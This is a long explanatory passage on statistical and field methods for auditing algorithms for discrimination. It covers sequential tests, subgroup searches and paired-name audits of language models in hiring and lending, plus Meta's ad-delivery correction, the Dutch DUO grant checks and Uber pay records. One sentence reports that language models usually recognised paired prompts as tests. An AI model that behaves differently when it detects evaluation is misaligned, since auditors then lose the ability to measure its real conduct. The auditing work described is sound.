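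In one test, researchers audited a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. Their method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. When they audited GPT-4.1-mini, which had to guess people's occupations from short biographies, their method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. With a permitted error of 0.05, the difference for this model was much smaller, at 148 queries versus 212.

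The method did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries to GPT-4.1-mini, probably because the stand-ins were so unlike it. For the same reason, Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the resulting range as a guarantee. Even a narrow range applies only to the chosen measure and cases on the day of the audit. Retraining the stand-ins after every batch also takes a lot of computing time, so a small organisation that saves money on queries may spend it on hardware.

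### Stopping when the answer is clear

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance keeps sending applications after the result is clear. A sequential audit, like the betting tests for live decisions, checks the evidence after each answer and stops when the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a version for auditors who can make only a limited number of queries.

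After each answer, the test finds the two selection rates that best explain the results if the gap is larger than the tolerance ε, and the two that best explain them if it is not. It then compares how probable the results are under each explanation:

Λ = ln [ highest probability with gap > ε / highest probability with gap ≤ ε ]

The system fails the audit when Λ reaches 2.77, where the results are 16 times as probable if the gap is too large as they are if it is acceptable. It passes when Λ falls to −1.56, where the results are nearly five times as probable if the gap is acceptable. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the audit is undecided.

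For the loan system and a 10-point tolerance, Λ would be about 2.5 after 1,000 applications from each group, so the audit would continue, even though the single test at the start of this section failed the system on the same data. A sequential audit needs stronger evidence because it checks the results repeatedly, and each check could lead to a wrong conclusion. But Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their thresholds from a simpler test and do not claim that these thresholds guarantee a particular error rate.

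The researchers tried the method on models that use US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, allowing a gap of up to 5 points between men and women. The auditor saw the decisions alone, the model's probability scores, or its logits, which are the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The table gives the usual verdict for one type of model and the average number of queries over 20 runs.

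| Measure and dataset | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, Adult | 17.2 points | Fail, 191 | Fail, 94 | Fail, 77 |
| Selection rates, California | 9.2 points | Fail, 2,349 | Fail, 2,157 | Fail, 708 |
| True positive rates, Adult | 7.5 points | Undecided, 2,751 | Undecided, 2,757 | Undecided, 2,512 |
| True positive rates, California | 2.0 points | Pass, 2,711 | Pass, 1,060 | Undecided, 3,329 |

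The audit found large gaps with few queries but often reached no verdict on gaps near the tolerance. When it had access only to decisions, it reached no verdict on the 7.5-point gap in 80% of runs and returned a fail in the other 20%. Wrong verdicts were rare, though one California model failed two of its 20 runs even though its gap in true positive rates was less than a point.

Scores can speed up an audit because they distinguish a narrow approval from an easy one. But comparing average scores doesn't measure the gap in decisions. If a bank gives every applicant from group A a score of 0.51 and every applicant from group B a score of 0.49, and approves anyone above 0.50, the average scores differ by 0.02 while the selection rates differ by 100 percentage points. An auditor can use scores to decide where to look, but should base the verdict on the decisions.

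A regulator should decide before an audit how to treat an inconclusive result. If it counts as a pass, operators benefit from restricting the number of queries. If it counts as a fail, a fair system could be penalised because the auditor ran out of test cases. The regulator could reasonably require the operator to allow more queries, up to a limit set in advance.

### Searching for subgroups nobody named

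These methods all compare groups that somebody chose beforehand, so they can miss discrimination against a combination of characteristics that nobody thought of. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 59,048 subgroups, because a subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore each characteristic. That is 3¹⁰ combinations, minus the one that ignores all ten and includes everybody. Testing every subgroup at the usual 5% level would produce about 2,950 false alarms even if the system were perfectly fair.

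Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, coined the title phrase for a system that looks fair on each characteristic alone but not on combinations. They measure the harm to a subgroup by multiplying its size by its distance from the average:

share of people in the subgroup × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. This keeps chance results in tiny subgroups from dominating the audit, but it also makes serious discrimination against a small subgroup look minor. The loan system approves 52.5% of applicants overall. If older women from B make up 2% of applicants and the system approves only 30% of them, the result is 0.02 × 0.225 = 0.0045. A subgroup containing half of all applicants would score 0.01 with a rate just two points below average. An auditor should therefore report the unweighted gaps as well.

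A computer can check 59,048 subgroups quickly, but 30 characteristics would give about 206 trillion. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to the machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts better than chance when no rule fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can always solve this problem, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of characteristics.

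The equivalence suggests a practical method, since ordinary learning software often performs well on problems that are hard in theory. The auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from protected characteristics alone. Suppose men and women from ethnicities A and B apply for loans in four equally large groups, and the system approves 40% of men from A, 60% of women from A, 60% of men from B and 40% of women from B. Each sex and each ethnicity has an approval rate of 50%. A model that predicts approval for women from A and men from B, and refusal for everyone else, will still be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The subgroups for which it predicts refusal, men from A and women from B, are the disadvantaged ones.

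The auditor should then measure the gap again on fresh cases, because the search picks the subgroup that looks worst, and it looks worst partly by chance. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is fair to every subgroup, since the software may have missed one that is treated unfairly. Kearns and colleagues consider only subgroups that a reasonably simple rule about protected characteristics can define, because any imperfect system is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it got wrong.

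The problem is common in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up experiments from 2019 in which standard methods for making models fairer often removed the gaps on single characteristics but left substantial gaps on combinations of characteristics.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The simplest protection against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 59,048 subgroups, each test would need a significance level of 0.05/59,048, or about one in 1.2 million. The margin of error for each gap becomes only about 2.5 times as wide, so an auditor needs about six times as many cases per subgroup for the same precision.

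The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroup audits. The auditor ranks the m subgroups from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the subgroup is treated fairly. For a limit of 10%, the auditor then finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.10 × k/m and flags the subgroups ranked 1 through k.

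Suppose an auditor tests ten subgroups and the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.021 and 0.045, with the rest above 0.2. The limits for those four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags the first three subgroups. Without a correction, the auditor would flag four at the 5% level, and with Bonferroni the auditor would flag only one. The 10% limit applies to an average over many audits, so the auditor can learn little from it about any particular flag. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if no subgroup is disadvantaged, every flag is false, and the limit then applies to the chance of raising any flag.

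Subgroups overlap, so a woman from B is counted with women, with members of B and with women from B. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for this. They draw a new sample of the same size from the recorded decisions, with some cases repeated and others left out, and recalculate every subgroup's gap. Repeating this many times shows how far off the estimates can be at the same time.

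They applied the method to COMPAS records for 6,781 people, divided into 58 subgroups by race, sex and age. It flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, while holding the expected share of false flags at 10%. To certify that a system treats subgroups adequately, they require all the bounds to hold at once with, for example, 95% confidence. This stricter standard is sensible because a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, whereas a false certificate may prevent a necessary one.

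### A hiring audit of 14 language models

The largest recent hiring audits send language models the same kind of paired applications that researchers once posted to employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, closely followed a 2022 field experiment at 108 large US companies, in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. They replaced the employers with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026:

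1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs.
2. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
3. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The model saw one candidate at a time.
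4. They compared the answers within each of the 24,024 pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired answers, uses only the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If names made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would be practically impossible by chance.

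Pairing also makes the audit more precise. Gao and colleagues had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, while two separate random samples of the same size would have had a margin of about 0.9 points if the model accepted around half the candidates. They calculated their margin by resampling whole advertisements, because the four pairs for one job are not independent.

| Model | Favoured names | Gap in points |
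|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black | 3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black | 1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black | 0.61 |

The other six models showed no clear gap. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, favoured Black names significantly at the 5% level, but not after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. In a similar test for sex on 13 models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and most of the others favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

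Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because developers changed how they train models after the initial stage. The result for newer models is convincing because it appears in models from several companies. But only one model in the study dates from 2023, so the evidence about the older generation is limited.

All 14 models would pass the race test with a tolerance of 5 points. That tolerance may be too loose, since a 3-point gap would affect about 3,000 decisions for every 100,000 applicants in each group. An operator also can't assume that a new version of its model will have the same bias as the last, or even a bias in the same direction.

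### A lending audit using neighbourhoods

Gaps were much larger when researchers changed an applicant's neighbourhood instead of the name. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real mortgage applications in five US states, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application and moved the copy to a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area, keeping the applicant's income, debts and requested loan the same. They sent the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models with four different instructions.

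Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of approval rates alone would have found little difference. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the original, so an applicant from a minority neighbourhood would have more to fix before applying again.

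Instructions against bias didn't reliably help, and in some cases the gaps grew. Agarwal and colleagues tried a general reminder of the law, an explicit order to ignore neighbourhood characteristics, and a prompt that told the model to act as a fair-lending examiner. Across the models, the instructions also widened the difference in how often the stated reason was "other", a reason that is hard for an applicant to contest.

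Two features of the design limit how far these figures apply to real lending. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which is a much clearer signal than a postcode. The study also used only applications that real lenders had refused. These applicants are probably closer to the borderline than most, so a small neighbourhood effect could change more decisions than it would among applicants in general.

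### How names, wording and format change the result

A name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as ethnicity or sex, so an auditor who uses only a few names may measure a reaction to those particular names rather than to the group. Auditors therefore use many names for each group. They should also check that the model picks up the intended signal. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added further clues to CVs, such as memberships of ethnic associations, and asked four models to identify each candidate's group. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

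The same study found that descriptive wording can matter as much as the name. It made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 CVs, with identical work histories. Besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, each acting as a recruiter and as a senior HR expert, estimated average salaries about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations.

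To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs with four of the models. The male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex would have overstated its effect. But real applicants may well describe themselves in these ways, so an employer still has reason to worry about the combined effect.

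An audit's result may also depend on which decision the model is asked to make. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women for interviews, while every model in Keita and colleagues' study gave men higher salaries. The studies used different CVs and only some of the same models, so they don't prove that the same model would do both, but they suggest that an employer should test each type of decision it plans to delegate.

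In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether a model's bias depends on how it is asked to judge applicants. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. To look for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions and rank four applicants at once.

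The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a clear difference after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. List order had at least as much influence as ethnicity, since candidates gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking by being listed first. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias, so the order should be random.

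Obvious tests produced no information. When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time and usually recognised that they were being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing these across ethnic groups.

Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect. The result at first seemed to reverse, with a difference of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black and White names in that part of the test had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. They tested only two alternative wordings, and only in hiring. Adding realistic details to the prompt, as Karvonen and Marks did, can have a much larger effect.

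Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in their ranking data to see whether the analysis would find them. It measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a difference of 0.10 from zero. Every audit that finds no discrimination should include such a check, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the system is fair or the test was too insensitive to detect discrimination.

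### Invented applicants and real ones

An auditor who invents applicants can easily create people who would never apply. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), for example, tests language models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with incomes drawn at random from between $40,000 and $150,000 and loans from between $200,000 and $1 million. If the draws are uniform and independent, about two thirds of the applicants request more than five times their yearly income. Such cases can still show whether a model reacts to a name, but the size of the difference between names may mean little for a real bank.

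Testing a system with invented applicants can understate its bias, because bias often affects only borderline cases. Suppose a bank's model approves borderline applicants from group A 20 percentage points more often than identical applicants from group B, and treats everyone else alike. If half of the bank's real applicants are borderline, the overall gap is 10 points, but an auditor who makes only a tenth of the invented applicants borderline will measure a gap of 2 points and may pass the system. Auditors can reduce this problem by altering copies of real applications, as Agarwal and colleagues did, or at least by matching the invented incomes and loans to published statistics.

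Paired applications also leave out any differences in income, job history and postcode between real applicants from A and B. The bank's loan system never receives a name, so a paired test of names would miss its 15-point gap.

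## Auditing a live service through test accounts, users and records

Many services give auditors no way to submit a test case and see the result. Facebook chooses which users see a housing advertisement and Uber sets what a driver earns from each trip, but outsiders cannot query either decision directly. Auditors have to join the service as customers, collect records from its users, or obtain the operator's own files.

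### Ways to get data from a live service

An auditor can open accounts that are identical except for one characteristic, make them all behave the same way, and record what the service shows each one. Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta published such a test of Google in 2015. Their software opened 1,000 fresh browsers, set the user's sex to male in half and female in the rest, and sent them all to the same job-hunting websites. Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the male half 1,852 times and to the female half 318 times. Because the software assigned the sexes at random, the researchers could attribute the difference to the sex setting, but they could not tell whether Google's algorithm was responsible or the coaching company had asked to reach men.

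A new account also has no history, while a real user may have years of clicks and purchases that influence what the service does. Invented people may not work at all where the operator checks identities, because it is hard to invent a bank customer with a credit record or a student with a registered address. On a service that connects people, fake accounts waste real people's time, as when an invented passenger calls a real driver.

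In a paired-advertisement audit, the auditor buys two advertisements, aims both at the same audience and compares who sees them, using the figures that the platform gives every advertiser. This measures how the platform treats real users, but the auditor sees only totals for the categories that the platform reports.

Users can also donate data, for example by sending in screenshots or installing a browser extension. Donated data show what real people experienced, but people decide for themselves whether to donate, which can skew the results. Suppose half the men and half the women on a delivery platform earn £12 an hour and the other half earn £18, so both sexes average £15. An appeal about women's pay attracts 100 low-paid women, 50 well-paid women, 50 low-paid men and 50 well-paid men. In the donated records, women average £14 an hour and men £15, even though their average pay on the platform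 is the same.

Legal access requests produce more detailed records. People in the EU and the UK can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which may include scores and classifications the app never displays. The company still decides how to organise the files, and the people who ask are still volunteers.

The operator's records cover everyone, including people who never suspected discrimination, so they avoid the selection bias of auditing through volunteers. But they rarely include group membership, and the auditor has to trust that they are complete. Without the decision rule, the auditor also can't tell from the records what the system would have decided given a different input.

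### Separating the algorithm from users and competitors

Suppose an auditor aims a job advertisement at equal numbers of men and women, and only 40% of the views come from women. The platform's algorithm may have favoured men, but women may also have spent less time on the platform that day, or other advertisers may have outbid the auditor for their attention. In a 2019 study, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology because advertisers compete for young women's attention, which makes them more expensive to reach.

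User behaviour and competition are confounders here, meaning that they affect the result and an observer could mistake their effect for the algorithm's. A second advertisement removes much of the problem. If it runs at the same time, with the same budget and audience, and women account for 55% of its views, then

difference = (shared conditions + effect of advertisement 2) − (shared conditions + effect of advertisement 1) = 15 points

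Both advertisements faced the same users and competitors, so these conditions cancel out. The remaining 15 points come from how the platform or its users reacted to the two advertisements.

Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. They targeted several job ads at the same Facebook audience. Ads for lumber jobs reached a group that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

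To test whether users caused the skewed delivery by clicking on different pictures, the researchers made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery remained skewed, so Facebook's automated reading of the pictures was at least partly responsible.

A platform could still argue that it was showing each job to the people qualified for it, so in 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann compared which users saw advertisements for jobs with the same requirements. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook's ad delivery reflected that split, while LinkedIn's did not. In 2024 they used a similar design and found racial skew in Facebook's delivery of advertisements for colleges.

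Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement, but it does report their region. The researchers used this to work out race:

1. They took a public voter file that lists each voter's race, sex and address. North Carolina publishes one.
2. They uploaded a target audience made up of Black voters from some regions and white voters from the others.
3. They read the race of the viewers from the regional totals.
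4. They swapped the regions and repeated the test, so that regional differences would not look like racial ones.

### Meta's built-in correction

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2022, alleging that its housing advertising discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Both parties settled at once. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the housing law allowed, stopped using one of its audience-selection tools for housing advertisements, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the system, and the department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

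VRS measures skewed delivery while an advertisement is running and tries to correct it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

1. Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement. It calculates each group's share of all the advertisement views in this audience over the past 30 days. This is the eligible ratio.
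2. Once the advertisement is running, Meta calculates each group's share of its views, the delivery ratio.
3. It adds up the differences between the two ratios and halves the total. The settlement calls the result the variance.
4. If the variance is too high, VRS changes the advertiser's bids to reach more of one group or less of another.

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience's views but account for 40% and 60% of the advertisement's views, respectively, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%.

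Changing a bid works because Meta holds an auction each time it has space for an advertisement. It ranks the competitors by

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

A bid of 2 with a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02 is worth 0.12, which loses to a competitor worth 0.13. Raising the bid by 20% brings the value to 0.14, and the advertisement wins. VRS changes the odds of winning and then measures again, whereas a fairness shield overrules decisions directly.

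The model that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual user's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta uses the sex that users report and infers their race from surname and postcode. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.

The settlement required the variance to be at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and at most 10% by estimated race for 81% of them. A consultancy, Guidehouse, checked compliance every four months. Meta had proposed Guidehouse and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, but it had no way to check the underlying data and received no information about cost.

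Imana and colleagues found three weaknesses in these terms. The first is that the measure counts views instead of people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the measured variance by sex is zero.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements on Meta, assuming that views are spread similarly across housing advertisements. If Meta left the most-viewed 19% of advertisements uncorrected, as the race target permits, 79% of all views would escape correction, compared with about 19% if it left out advertisements at random. They did not find that Meta leaves out the most-viewed advertisements, but the compliance figures could not rule it out.

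The third weakness is that Meta can meet the targets by levelling down, which means showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other group.

### The outside audit of Meta's correction

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running advertisements as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Running a real housing advertisement without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six advertisements for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each for sex and for race on three audiences of 30,000 people, giving 36 pairs.

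Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 views. The 72 advertisements therefore cost at most $1,440, not counting the researchers' time.

| | Without VRS | With VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Variance by race below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Variance by sex below 5% | 15 of 18 | At least as many |

VRS clearly reduced racial skew, but there had been little skew by sex to correct. The measurement is slightly circular because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios and used the average delivery of the advertisements with VRS as a stand-in. If VRS had pushed all these advertisements towards the same wrong target, their variance would still have looked small. This is unlikely, because Meta's figures on how many of the uploaded voters it had matched to accounts implied an audience that was 43% Black and 55%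 female, and delivery under VRS averaged 42% and 55%.

VRS reduced the skew, but with it on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Advertisers don't see how VRS changes their bids, so they wouldn't know why they were paying more.

VRS can help a disadvantaged group even if it shrinks the total audience. Suppose an advertisement reaches 1,000 people, 350 of them Black, and VRS reduces the total to 902 but raises the Black share to 42%. The advertisement then reaches 379 Black people, 29 more than before, and 127 fewer white people. Imana and colleagues examined the hair product's numbers for each group. Meta showed that product mostly to Black users and women when VRS was off. In four of the six pairs, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups, including the group that had been seeing less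 of the advertisement. One product is too little evidence to say how often this happens with housing.

Meta also applies VRS voluntarily to advertisements for jobs and credit, but its effect there was much weaker. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the hair product's audience with no label, 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as housing. This test again used only one product and three audiences. Meta has not committed to the same limits outside housing, so a weaker correction would not breach the settlement.

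The researchers then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with VRS, each group's reach was higher and the cost per person was lower. A housing advertiser couldn't do this alone, because the settlement bars Meta from offering targeting options related to protected characteristics. Meta could divide the budget itself, but allocating money explicitly by race and sex might draw a legal challenge. The comparison shows that most of the extra cost of VRS comes from the way Meta built it and could be avoided.

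This paired design controls for competition less well than the earlier designs. Two copies of the same advertisement would have bid against each other for the same users, so the researchers gave each copy a separate audience. Competitors may have bid more for one audience than for the other, and three repetitions only partly average this out. The researchers also skipped the region swap to save money. The pairs measure the effect of the housing label, which would include anything else Meta does differently with housing advertisements. The published audit contains no response from Meta.

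### The Dutch student grant checks

DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a points system to decide whose address to check. Students got more points if they took a vocational course, were younger or lived closer to their parents. An 18-year-old vocational student who lived around the corner from their parents was more likely to attract attention than a 22-year-old at a university across the country, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Staff worked down a list ranked by score and chose whom to investigate, and inspectors then visited those students' homes.

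In 2010, before the rule existed, it was already known that staff mainly picked vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. But the case became public only in June 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about their clients. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, reports that 367 of the 376 students whom the lawyers had helped in these cases had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, so this could not prove discrimination, but it prompted two investigations.

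The accountancy firm PwC, working for the education ministry, used migration figures for whole postcodes and could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases alike. Algorithm Audit, which DUO had hired, got better data with the help of the national statistics office:

1. DUO sent the office its records, with each student's citizen number, course, age, distance from parents, risk category and the outcome of any check.
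2. The office linked these to its own data on where the students and their parents were born.
3. It returned counts by origin for 1,401 groups of students. It rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for very small groups.

The auditors could therefore compare groups without seeing any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these results for 2014:

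| Step | Students | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | – |
| Rated high-risk by the rule | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Had a visit that found nothing wrong | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Had a visit that found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% | – |

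These figures cover every student who held the grant on one date in 2014, so they have no sampling error.

Algorithm Audit traced the rule's part of the disparity to two of its three criteria, education level and distance from parents. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those on the lowest vocational courses but 13% of those at university. They also made up over 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents but 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. The third criterion, age, reduced the disparity because these students were older on average and the rule gave older students fewer points, but it did not offset the other two.

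Staff then widened the gap. Among students the rule had rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be checked as those of Dutch origin. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. They said the work instructions could have widened the gap, for example by exempting student halls from visits, but finding the cause was outside their assignment.

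Auditing the algorithm alone would have been inadequate in 2019, because its high-risk ratings showed no disadvantage for students with a non-European background as a group. These students were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely), but staff selected them 3.6 times as often. Within the group, the algorithm gave high ratings disproportionately often to the Dutch-born children of migrants. But DUO often didn't know where the parents of students born abroad lived, so it put many of these students in an "unknown" category, which lowered the group's overall rate of high-risk ratings.

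The 2014 figures imply that inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and in about one in six visits to everyone else. This difference could be used to defend the checks. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mostly to excessive checking, but extra checks can't explain the higher rate per visit. These students may have misused the grant more often, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The available data are not enough to tell which, because the random samples were too small and the auditors could not examine the visits themselves. The inspectors' findings were also not always reliable, as students won one in four of the court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine.

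In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origin. Their software repeatedly divided the 2014 students into clusters by course, age and distance, looking for clusters with different shares of high-risk ratings. It used 80% of the records to form the clusters and the rest to test the differences.

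| | Share rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2 | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk ratings contained the most students with a non-European background. But the software clustered students by the same three criteria that the rule used to score them, so it was bound to find large differences in risk ratings. Only the figures from the statistics office showed that those differences were related to origin. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a starting point for human experts. It would be more useful for a complicated model than for a rule with three criteria that anyone can read.

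The education minister dropped the risk profile soon after the press reports and told DUO to choose students at random. A large enough random sample would also provide the missing evidence on how common misuse is in each group. The government apologised in March 2024.

According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based the criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, and that it had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had also failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

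Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that in October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process is invalid. The next month, the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

### What Uber drivers' records revealed

An audit based on access requests needs no more cooperation from the operator than the law requires. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such requests to study how Uber pays drivers in the UK. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app no longer showed drivers what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask.

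Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests on behalf of 258 drivers. A reply typically contained 40 to 45 files, and the replies together covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The files included passengers' fares but no number linking a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time. They could not do this for the year before dynamic pricing because Uber had changed what the fare field recorded. The researchers also met drivers to decide what to measure.

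| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, by Uber's definition of working time (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per driver hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Uber's mean share of fares stayed at 25%, which supports a spokesman's earlier statement to the BBC that the company's share had been stable for years. But Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares and a smaller percentage of cheap ones, so its revenue per hour rose by 38%. Drivers could not have worked this out from a weekly average.

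Pay also became harder to predict from past trips. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well, with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. One trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it.

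The study did not test for discrimination. Binns and colleagues recorded drivers' sex and age only to describe the sample, and did not compare pay between protected groups. About 4% of the drivers were women, or around ten people, which is far too few for a reliable comparison. The study did find that the change affected individual drivers unequally. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The drivers who did better tended to accept more of the trips Uber offered them, but the differences were small, and nothing in the study connects them to a protected characteristic.

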